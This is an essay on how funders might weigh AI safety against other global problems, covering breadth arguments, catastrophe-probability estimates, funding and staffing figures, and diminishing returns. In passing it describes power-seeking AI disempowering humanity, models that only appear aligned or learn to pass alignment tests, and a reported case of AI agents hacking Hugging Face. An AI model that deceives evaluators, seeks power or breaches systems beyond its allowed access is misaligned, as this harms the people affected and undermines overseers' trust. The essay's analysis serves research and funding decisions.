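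80,000 Hours does not draw that conclusion. It considers great power war a top problem, but also a difficult and relatively crowded one. It roughly estimates that 13,000 people work on the most relevant issues, counting 5% of 250,000 American government staff in related fields and 5% of 10,000 people in think tanks and universities. It earlier estimated that about 400 people worked on existential risks from AI, though that field has grown quickly since. It is also unclear which policies would reduce the risk of great power war. Scholars disagree about when deterrence works, and some argue that large nuclear arsenals make major wars rarer but small wars more common.

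Someone who wants to prevent the release of a biological weapon may therefore achieve more by working on controls for biological agents, where there are more concrete proposals, than by trying to reduce tension. That work doesn't reduce the other four risks, but it can still be the better choice if it removes a much larger fraction of the one risk it addresses.

Economic growth and good institutions are also broad causes, and the case for them draws on history. The EA Forum entry quotes the writer Brian Tomasik, who imagines an altruist in 1800 trying to do the most good. This person would know almost nothing of modern economics, physics or biology and would almost certainly choose the wrong specific problem, but might have guessed that peace, wisdom and cooperative institutions would matter. The writer Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman in 1500 who spends his life studying the Devil to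 prevent the end of the world. He would have done more good by contributing to economic growth, which eventually helped pay for vaccines.

The philosopher Toby Ord replies that the comparison with earlier centuries is misleading. Most existential risk today comes from technologies developed since the mid-twentieth century, so people can now see much of what they need to work on. Ord adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more funding than narrow work. If returns are logarithmic, a cause with 10,000 times the money has to do 10,000 times as much good with each doubling of its budget for an extra dollar to do as much good there as in the smaller cause.

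This is a good argument for AI safety, but it depends on treating AI safety as narrow and neglected. A supporter who then adds that AI deserves priority because it affects everything is again using the reasoning that favoured economic growth.

### Neglect varies, and "AI" is too large a unit

Wide effects also attract money. Banks pay for protection against AI-assisted fraud because they bear the losses, and ministers respond when parents complain about chatbots. Far fewer people have a reason to pay for rules about who may claim resources in space. Averaging neglect across AI as a whole would hide these differences.

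MacAskill gives an example from the labour market. In 2025, some employers offered technical safety researchers starting pay of about $1 million a year, including equity, and several fellowships were training newcomers. There were hardly any such routes into many other areas, such as AI-enabled coups, AI persuasion and space governance. The pay shows that companies compete for technical researchers, but it is weaker evidence that the important safety questions are getting attention, since a developer may pay mainly for research that improves its own products.

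The word "AI" covers problems that have little else in common. Preventing chatbots from giving children harmful advice requires product testing, age checks and consumer law, and regulators can learn from complaints and medical records. Preventing loss of human control requires methods of detecting when a model only appears to share its developer's goals, and nobody can learn about the worst outcome by waiting for cases. The two problems differ in expected loss, in the fraction of that loss a project could remove and in how much others already spend on them.

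A funder who gives "AI" a single score may take its scale from loss of control, its tractability from child safety and its neglectedness from space governance. The combined score would look impressive but would not describe any project a donor could fund. Scoring the narrower problems separately is better.

### Shared causes and problems without an owner

Supporters of the breadth argument can reply that many AI harms have a common cause. Copies of a model share its faults, so a developer who corrects a dangerous fault protects every customer at once. In the ten-domain example, a correction that removed 1% of the loss everywhere would avert $1 billion, two and a half times as much as the specialised project. Governance can have the same advantage, since a rule that requires testing before release applies to a model whatever its customers plan to do with it.

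This is a sound use of breadth, because it gives a reason to expect that the fraction removed is above zero in many domains. But it covers only harms that pass through the shared cause. If a general intends a coup, a system aligned with his or her intentions could make it easier, and the fraction removed in that domain could be negative. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger may arrive before AI takeover, since AI could seize power more easily with help from people who already have some.

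Developers can respond by deciding in advance what their systems should refuse to do, but making a system reliable does not settle that question. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI instructed to obey both the American constitution and the president, which then receives a presidential order that may be unconstitutional. Someone has to decide how sure the AI must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses.

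Another reply is that no one else is responsible for some AI problems. Health ministries will fight malaria whether or not AI funders take an interest, but few institutions see it as their job to prevent an AI-enabled coup or to decide how companies should treat AI systems that might be conscious. A summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the wider set of challenges "alarmingly neglected", while many people concentrate on a single one, such as AI takeover. This reply applies only to problems that really are neglected, so it does little to support work on cybersecurity, where companies and governments already have strong reasons to act.

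### Breadth as a reason for more kinds of AI work

If AI creates many separate problems, alignment research may not be the only AI work worth funding. The main objection is that the other problems can wait, because misaligned superintelligence would take over and make them irrelevant, while aligned superintelligence would solve them better than people can today. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems, such as nanotechnology. It will probably come late, and they see limited value in preparing for it now beyond having a few people develop expertise.

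MacAskill and Moorhouse think other problems cannot wait. Someone could use AI of intermediate ability to take lasting control of a country, and no one else could later use a superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the new ruler would own it. Treaties take years to negotiate and can last for decades. The last significant agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements by around 2027.

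Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, so they could agree in advance to share. Once one had won, it would have no reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such a deal is possible only "in principle", and a winner might break it unless the loser could enforce it.

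In his later essay, MacAskill goes further and argues that an extra person in these areas is generally worth more than an extra person in technical safety or safety-related governance. But the areas have few organisations that could employ newcomers, much like work on AI takeover in about 2014, so he expects most people to pursue other careers for now and perhaps switch later. The shortage of organisations would also limit what a large donation could do.

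The argument also depends on how likely AI takeover is. Rules for settling space are useful only if people are still in control when settlement begins, so the expected value of work on them falls in proportion to the chance of takeover, by 10% if that chance is 10% and by 90% if it is 90%. MacAskill concedes that his case may look very weak to someone who thinks takeover very likely, but he reports that some people much more worried about takeover than he is also support the wider work.

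Only some of this wider work is AI safety effort. Preventing an AI-enabled coup clearly counts, since a coup would be a severe harm from advanced AI, but space governance and the welfare of AI systems mostly fall outside the definition. A donor who gives weight to how wide AI's effects are might therefore move some money from AI safety to other problems that AI creates.

### A test for claims of breadth

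Suppose a charity asks for $20 million for AI safety because AI touches health, finance, elections and defence. A funder can ask:

1. **What will the money buy?** The answer should be a project, such as testing models that hospitals use, with a cost and a date.
2. **Where does the project reduce harm, and by what fraction?** Any domain for which the charity cannot explain how the project would help gets a zero. Any domain the project could make worse gets a negative number.
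3. **Does everything depend on one uncertain step?** If the project needs a new law, multiply the benefits that depend on it by the chance that the law passes.
4. **Has the charity counted any loss twice?** An AI-assisted attack on a hospital may appear under both health and defence.
5. **Who would pay for this anyway?** Banks may cover the work on finance, in which case the charity's money adds value only in the other three domains.
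6. **Would the argument work equally well for peace or economic growth?** If it would, breadth has not given the funder a reason to choose AI.
7. **What could the best specialised project do with the same $20 million?** The broad project should get the money only if its total, after all these corrections, is larger.

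## Estimating the harm from AI and from other global problems

The formula for value per dollar needs an expected loss for each problem. Health agencies can estimate the loss from malaria because it occurs every year. No AI system has killed a large part of humanity, so a funder has to calculate the expected loss from the probability of such a catastrophe, and published estimates of that probability differ by more than a hundredfold.

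### Problems with a yearly toll

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024 and tuberculosis about 1.23 million. Most people who die of malaria are young children. At sixty DALYs per death, malaria caused roughly 37 million DALYs that year, before counting illness among survivors. Air pollution contributed to about 7.9 million deaths in 2023, according to the Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air 2025*. That figure comes from the international Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the harm from hundreds of diseases and risks. Heart disease and strokes kill about 19 million people a year.

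Even these figures come partly from models. Many countries with a lot of malaria register only some of their deaths, and doctors rarely write "air pollution" on a death certificate. Researchers infer pollution's share of deaths from heart disease, strokes and lung disease from studies of exposure, so adding air pollution deaths to heart disease deaths would count many people twice. WHO estimates that air pollution causes about 7 million deaths, which is within 15% of the other estimate.

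WHO projects that climate change will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. The projection leaves out wars and any collapse of food supplies, so it doesn't estimate the harm from the worst outcomes.

### Estimating an event that has never happened

For some rare events, a forecaster can count similar past cases, known as a reference class. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, did this for pandemics that kill the equivalent of a million people in a year. Over the previous century, 12 years passed that threshold, but they belonged to only four episodes. With a 4% chance of a new episode each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5%. Treating all 12 years as separate events would give 72%. The group then listed reasons to lower the estimate, such as better treatments, and reasons to raise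 it, such as public resistance to restrictions after COVID.

There is no agreed reference class for AI. A sceptic may compare it to earlier new technologies, none of which has ended humanity, while a pessimist may compare it to the arrival of a more capable species, which has driven many other species extinct.

A scenario model breaks the event into steps and multiplies their probabilities. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six steps, each assuming that the earlier ones had happened by 2070:

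| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building powerful AI agents becomes feasible | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in damaging ways | 65% |
| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in Carlsmith's model gives about 5%. Lowering every step by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, and raising every step by ten, with a ceiling of 100%, gives 13%. The model makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but small biases in the same direction compound. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

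Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. As Scher and colleagues note, the question assumed that AI would come to outperform humans at all tasks, so someone who gives that an 80% chance would lower the 5% to 4%. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted replied, and worried ones may have been more likely to do so. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone good at predicting wars, politics or the failure of institutions.

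### Ord's table and the 2022 tournament

The best-known comparison across risks is in *The Precipice* (2020), where Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. His figures are personal judgements that allow for the efforts people will probably make to reduce the risks, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

Two years later the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. From June to October 2022, participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group of experts or superforecasters, and later worked in mixed teams. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what other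 skilled forecasters would answer. It also gave prizes for good written explanations of their forecasts.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The figures given here are its median forecasts for 2100.

| Risk | Ord: existential catastrophe in 100 years | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Experts: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Experts: extinction |
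|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | – | – | – |
| All risks | 17% | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Experts' estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI was about eight times that of superforecasters, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Part of the disagreement was about how powerful AI would become. When superforecasters assumed that human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI more than quadrupled. Concern about AI is common among effective altruists, and about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

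The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In the institute's surveys of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million after the institute changed the format and the examples. Experts are probably less swayed by such cues, but the tournament's briefing on AI included earlier estimates, several of which were 5%.

Some people give much higher figures. An EA Forum post, *Is it so much to ask*, argues that no reliable combined forecast of existential risk exists. It gives low-confidence personal estimates for 2100: 50% for AI, 1% for an engineered pandemic, 0.3% for nuclear war and 0.1% for climate change.

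### How the forecasters have done since

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about clean technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

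The inaccurate forecasts of AI progress are a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk, which was partly based on an expectation of slow progress. They don't show that the experts' 3% is right, because a forecaster can be correct about AI's progress in mathematics and wrong about how a powerful system would behave. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Accuracy was also unrelated to forecasters' views of long-term risk, so a funder can't simply adopt the opinions of the best short-term forecasters. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

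The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did. Superforecasters gave about 32% and had raised their expectations more than experts had over nine months. Assuming that AI will outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job this century, the median expert expected this to happen by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

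These answers are about how important AI is, not how likely it is to cause a disaster. Most experts (57.5%) also expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, but a person can expect a positive effect and still give catastrophe a 5% chance.

### Mismatched definitions

The most common error in comparing these estimates is treating different outcomes as the same. Ord and the superforecasters may barely disagree about nuclear war, even though Ord puts the risk at 0.1% and the superforecasters put it at 4%. Ord counts only wars that permanently destroy humanity's prospects, and the superforecasters' estimate for extinction through nuclear war is 0.074%.

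The choice of outcome can also reverse a ranking. Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Comparing the catastrophe figure for nuclear war with the extinction figure for AI would wrongly make nuclear war look like ten times the risk, and the opposite mix would make AI look like 29 times the risk.

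Other studies use lower thresholds. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) relies on a tournament question about an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. In the institute's 2024 study of nuclear risk, experts gave a 5% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. In its 2025 study of biological risk, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a team of expert virologists. Because the thresholds differ, none of these figures is directly comparable with Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics.

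People often quote a "p(doom)" without defining it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) defines it as usually meaning the probability of human extinction this century. The paper also models cases in which AI takes over first and extinction follows much later. A takeover in 2090 that led to extinction in 2110 would be an existential catastrophe this century, but would not count as extinction by 2100. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 10–25% chance that things go catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could include disasters that humanity survives.

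News reports also leave out details. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated the chance that AI kills everyone. In Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026), the headline gave the figure as 10% within ten years, while the summary gave it as 10% in the future "without proper safeguards". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported it as more than 10%. A funder should look for the original wording, particularly because Ord's 10% assumes that people will make some effort to prevent the disaster.

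Professional forecasters make such mistakes too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents its expert panel, originally reported survey answers as the probability of a scenario. The survey had asked what share of the panel would later judge that the scenario had come about. The institute corrected the error after criticism.

Before comparing two estimates, a funder should write down each estimate's outcome, deadline and any conditions, and whether it accounts for future safety work.

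### Low risk now and high risk later

The most direct evidence on present risk comes from reviews of AI companies' own safety arguments. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The evaluation organisation METR reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

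The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. Unpublished examples in the internal version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A separate assessment in November was based on much fuller access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

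A system that is safe mainly because it can't do much becomes less safe as it improves, unless something else keeps it safe. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% this year and doubles every year. It is still only 0.16% in the fifth year, but the total over ten years is about 10%. Under these invented figures, someone could call today's risk low and still estimate a 10% risk for the decade.

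The tournament's forecasters expected such a rise. Superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe a 0.01% chance by 2030 and 0.73% by 2050, while experts gave 0.35% and 5%. Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) judged in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models were fairly well aligned, but he remained very worried about future ones.

Estimating how quickly the risk will grow is much harder. Anthropic says one limit of its analysis is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A model may also have learned to do well on alignment tests without becoming safer. So although METR's reviews are good evidence about the next few months, they are poor evidence about 2040.

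### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think governments should not base policy on these numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers three possible grounds for a probability: past cases, a tested theory, and the judgement of forecasters. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting craters and calculating orbits. AI has neither a good set of comparable past cases nor a tested theory.

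Forecasters' skill at predicting very rare events is almost impossible to check. Suppose one forecaster gives each of twenty disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.01%. If none happens, both will score almost perfectly, although their estimates differ a hundredfold. The institute also found no link between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk, which strengthens this objection.

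Supporters of estimates reply that choosing between problems implies an estimate even if nobody states one. For example, a ministry with $1 billion could save about 333,000 children from malaria at $3,000 each, or fund AI work that would reduce by a tenth the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people. The AI work saves more lives in expectation if the chance of catastrophe without it is above about 0.4%. A ministry that chooses the malaria work because nobody knows this probability is acting as if it were below 0.4%.

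The reply is right, but the ministry's choice implies only an upper limit on its estimate of the risk, and that limit assumes the work would remove a tenth of the risk. Someone who thought it would remove a thousandth could choose malaria and still believe the chance was 10%. The objection is also stronger against some policies than others. A grant for testing models wastes a limited sum if the risk turns out to be tiny, while a long ban on advanced AI could deprive the world of new medicines. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that help across a wide range of possible futures, which is sensible when such measures exist. But a ministry still has to decide how much to spend on them, which requires some idea of how much harm they might prevent.

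### Carrying a range forward

A range reflects uncertainty better than a single figure, but only if it is used throughout the calculation. Many comparisons start with a range such as 0.4% to 10%, choose 3% for convenience and then present a ranking as if 3% were known.

To compare the tournament's estimates with malaria, a funder can convert them into expected deaths per year. The calculation below assumes a population of 8 billion and a risk spread over 75 years. It also assumes that extinction kills everyone and that any lesser catastrophe kills exactly 10%, the lowest share that fits the definition.

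> expected deaths per year = [(chance of catastrophe − chance of extinction) × 800 million + chance of extinction × 8 billion] ÷ 75

For AI, the superforecasters' figures give 14 million expected deaths from lesser catastrophes and about 30 million from extinction, or roughly 600,000 a year.

| Problem | Superforecasters' figures | Experts' figures |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 600,000 | 4.2 million |
| Nuclear war | 500,000 | 1.4 million |
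| Engineered pandemics | 95,000 | 1.3 million |

Malaria kills 610,000 people a year, almost the same as the superforecasters' figure for AI, while air pollution kills 7.9 million, more than any figure in the table. The estimates for the three risks are probably low, because a catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth of humanity without causing extinction. Subtracting one median from another also gives only an approximate result. The table counts people alive today and leaves out everyone who would never be born after an extinction, an omission that could matter enormously to a funder who values future generations.

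Counting extinction alone, AI's expected toll exceeds malaria's if the probability of extinction is above about 0.6%, and air pollution's if it is above about 7.4%. A funder who cares only about the size of the present-day toll would therefore rank AI below both problems on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, above malaria but below air pollution on the experts' 3%, and above both only on the most worried estimates, such as 10%.

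If a calculation needs one number, the funder should average the probabilities, weighting each by how much it trusts the source. With equal weights, 0.4%, 3% and 10% average about 4.5%. Dropping the 10% estimate lowers the average to 1.7%, so the funder should publish both results and explain why the highest estimate deserves its weight.

Uncertainty grows when several such figures are multiplied. Suppose the chance of catastrophe, the number of deaths and the share of the risk that a project removes could each be ten times higher or lower than the best guess. If all three were wrong by that much in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 1,000, but this is unlikely. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined range is about 54 times either way (10 raised to the square root of 3). Errors that share a cause, such as a general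 tendency to exaggerate what AI can do, would widen the range. A project that looks five times better than another on best guesses could therefore easily be the worse of the two.

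## Estimating what extra money and people can achieve

A 3% risk of extinction is a reason to fund AI safety only if funding can lower that risk. How much an extra dollar would lower it depends partly on how much money and how many people the field already has. Published figures give a rough idea of the current effort, but nobody has measured how much that effort reduces the risk.

### Money for AI safety

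Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives a higher figure for 2025, over $400 million, which Coefficient supplied privately. The difference may be policy grants, which the description of the $351 million does not mention.

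Many of these commitments cover several years. Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Counting $1 billion of commitments as $1 billion of work done in 2026 therefore overstates the size of the field.

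80,000 Hours estimates that donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017 and had given less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026. It cites an estimate that Coefficient Giving supplied well over half of this funding through 2024. If that is still true, philanthropists will commit between $1 billion and $2 billion in 2026. Funders' own totals overlap, so adding them up would give too high a figure. For example, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than its main backer in 2025, across all its causes.

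The OpenAI Foundation could soon rival Coefficient. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, but the foundation granted only about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* ("OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has assets of $167 billion, making it the largest charity in the United States") reports that it approved $1 billion in commitments in the eight months to December 2026. These sums cover all the foundation's causes, including disease research, so only part of them counts as AI safety funding.

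Company spending is the largest gap in the figures. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 85 full-time technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. If each earned the $1 million a year that some employers were offering in 2025, their pay would total $85 million a year, before computing costs. Readers of the analysis thought its company figures were too low. Olson (2026) guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. At the same pay, 300 people would cost $300 million a year. It is also hard to say which company work counts as safety work, since the same researcher may make a model both safer and easier to sell.

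| What the figure measures | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's AI commitments | $168 million (2024), $351 million (2025), over $1 billion (2026, expected) | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, including multi-year grants |
| Coefficient's biosecurity grants | $30 million (2024), $65 million (2025), over $150 million (2026 so far) | Biosecurity only |
| All AI safety philanthropy to mid-2026 | Under $5 billion | All years together, without company or government spending |
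| OpenAI Foundation commitments | $1 billion in eight months | All causes |
| GiveWell's grants | $418 million (2025), about $1 billion (2026, expected) | Mostly health programmes in poor countries |

80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists spend about $1 billion a year on biosecurity, but only a small fraction of that goes towards preventing pathogens that could threaten humanity. This work may now receive less funding than AI safety does.

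### People

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that in September 2025 the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, governance, advocacy and similar work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The count for each organisation is an intuitive guess based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The paper gives annual growth of 21% for technical staff and about 30% for the rest. If both groups kept growing at those rates, the field had the equivalent of about 1,400 full-time staff by September 2026.

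One reader pointed out that the estimates for earlier years keep rising, perhaps because the count tends to miss people who are new to the field. If so, the true technical figure for 2025 could be 50–100% higher than estimated, at 900 to 1,200 people. The non-technical figure could be too high, because some institutes on the list work on AI ethics and policy much more broadly.

### Is AI safety still neglected?

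How AI safety funding compares with global health funding depends heavily on which funders are counted. In 2026 Coefficient Giving will commit about as much to AI safety as GiveWell expects to grant for global health. But GiveWell is only a small part of its field. Coefficient's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) points out that global health also has the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and Bloomberg Philanthropies. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that about $40 billion a year would equal four or five Gates Foundations, which implies that the foundation spends $8 billion to $10 billion a year.

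Far more people work on climate change than on AI safety. Britain alone had about 690,900 full-time green jobs in 2023, nearly 500 times the estimated AI safety workforce worldwide. Most people in green jobs are not researchers, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in research effort.

The gap between safety and capability spending is just as wide. The five companies leading the data centre boom are on course to invest over $800 billion in 2026, at least 400 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety. But a funder estimating neglectedness should count only the resources already devoted to the same problem. Capability spending does not use up opportunities for safety work, and may even create more of them. It probably also makes the problem larger and more urgent, but that belongs in the estimate of scale. Resources for AI safety have grown quickly, so although the field is still small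 for a problem of its possible size, it is much less neglected than it was in 2022.

### Logarithmic returns

With logarithmic returns, where each doubling of resources buys equal progress, the value of the next dollar is the slope of the curve:

> total progress = k × ln(resources)
>
> value of the next dollar = k ÷ resources

Here k is a constant that describes how hard the problem is. Tripling a field's budget cuts the value of the next dollar to a third. Coefficient's AI commitments will have grown nearly threefold between 2025 and 2026 and sixfold since 2024. If the whole field grew at the same rate, the next dollar in 2026 would do about a third as much good as in 2025 and a sixth as much as in 2024.

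The same rule applies to careers. In 2022 one more person added 0.25% to a field of 400 people, while one more now adds about 0.07% to a field of 1,400. If the rule holds, a typical newcomer contributes less than a third as much as one did in 2022. Someone with a rare skill may still contribute far more.

The evidence for logarithmic returns is thin. Berger and Oehlsen, writing for Coefficient (then Open Philanthropy) in 2023, described them as a starting assumption about returns to research and advocacy. They expected returns to fall less steeply for programmes that deliver goods such as bed nets, because a charity can often repeat the same programme in another district.

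GiveWell's recent growth is a partial test of how quickly returns diminish as spending grows. GiveWell compares every programme with a benchmark, the good done by giving cash to people who live on about $2.15 a day (GiveWell, 2026). Its funding bar is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will make a grant. In 2026 it lowered the bar from 8 to 6 times the benchmark while expecting its grants to grow from $418 million to about $1 billion (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). If returns were logarithmic, the bar would have had to fall to about 3.3 times the benchmark.

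Flatter returns explain only part of this. GiveWell attributes roughly $90 million of the year's grants to the lower bar. The list of opportunities also grew along with the money. GiveWell's research team had grown from 38 to 79 people over two years and found more programmes worth funding, and cuts in foreign aid had opened up funding gaps.

The list of funding opportunities in AI safety can also grow. Researchers have new behaviour to study as models become more capable, and organisations that started with small grants can now use large ones. If funding triples, the next dollar therefore does not necessarily do a third as much good, but anyone who thinks it does more than that should be able to name the new opportunities.

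### Money, staff, grantmakers and compute

Large AI safety funders often report that they lack the staff to spend their money well. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) made a quick, low-confidence estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If they had $1 billion a year to give, each would direct $17 million to $33 million on average. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient, had regularly seen proposals fail or wait because nobody had time to evaluate them, even though they were plausibly good enough to fund.

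Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, made the same case in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). A new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The hire therefore avoids a year's delay, which is worth less than $30 million. If the delay would reduce the value of the grants by a fifth, the hire adds the equivalent of $6 million. If transformative AI is only a few years away, the reduction could be much larger.

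Some readers disputed the shortage. One named five established organisations that could each use another $10 million, and noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder, relies on temporary grantmakers who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want to depend less on Coefficient, some are waiting for a review, and others could use more money productively but not well enough to meet Coefficient's bar. In that last case, good projects are scarce, and extra grantmakers help only if they find or create better ones. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient, said that a lack of staff had held back grantmaking, but that a search for missed opportunities turned up surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund.

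Hazell, Muehlhauser and 80,000 Hours base their evidence on direct experience, but they also have reasons to stress the shortage. Hazell and Muehlhauser were both encouraging people to become grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours gets most of its money from Coefficient.

Experienced researchers and founders are also scarce. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages grantees to offer higher salaries. Higher pay can attract talent from outside the field, but it also means that spending grows faster than the amount of work done. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers at $200,000 each. If a donor doubles its budget to $40 million and pay rises to $300,000, the laboratory can employ 133 researchers, a third more than before. If returns to labour are logarithmic, the gain is about 40% of what doubling the number of researchers would achieve.

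Compute, the processing power needed to train and test models, is easier to buy than experience. Coefficient encourages grantees to ask for larger compute budgets because some technical research is impossible without them. A team with good experiments waiting for computer time can use extra money almost at once.

A donor can find out which limit applies by asking a charity what it would do over the next year with twice its budget. If it would hire, the donor should ask where the new staff would come from. Someone who moves from another safety organisation adds much less to the field than someone who would otherwise work outside it.

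### Judging tractability from past results

In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. According to Berger, whom Hazell cites, MATS now runs several cohorts of around 100 people a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That is a large return in careers for a small grant, but MATS admits only 4–7% of applicants, and people that capable might have entered the field without it. Hazell also chose MATS as an example because it succeeded, and many of the other successes Hazell knows of are too sensitive to publish.

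Donors have also funded expertise that companies use. When OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that such groups would not exist without donors, and that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. This is good evidence that grants can produce useful organisations, but weaker evidence that they reduce catastrophic risk, because nobody knows how much analysing one breach lowers the chance of a much larger disaster.

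For new grants, funders mostly rely on judgement. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers use rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They also make rough calculations for narrower questions, such as the chance that a bill will pass. Coefficient sets a numerical bar for its global health grants but does not apply it to AI safety.

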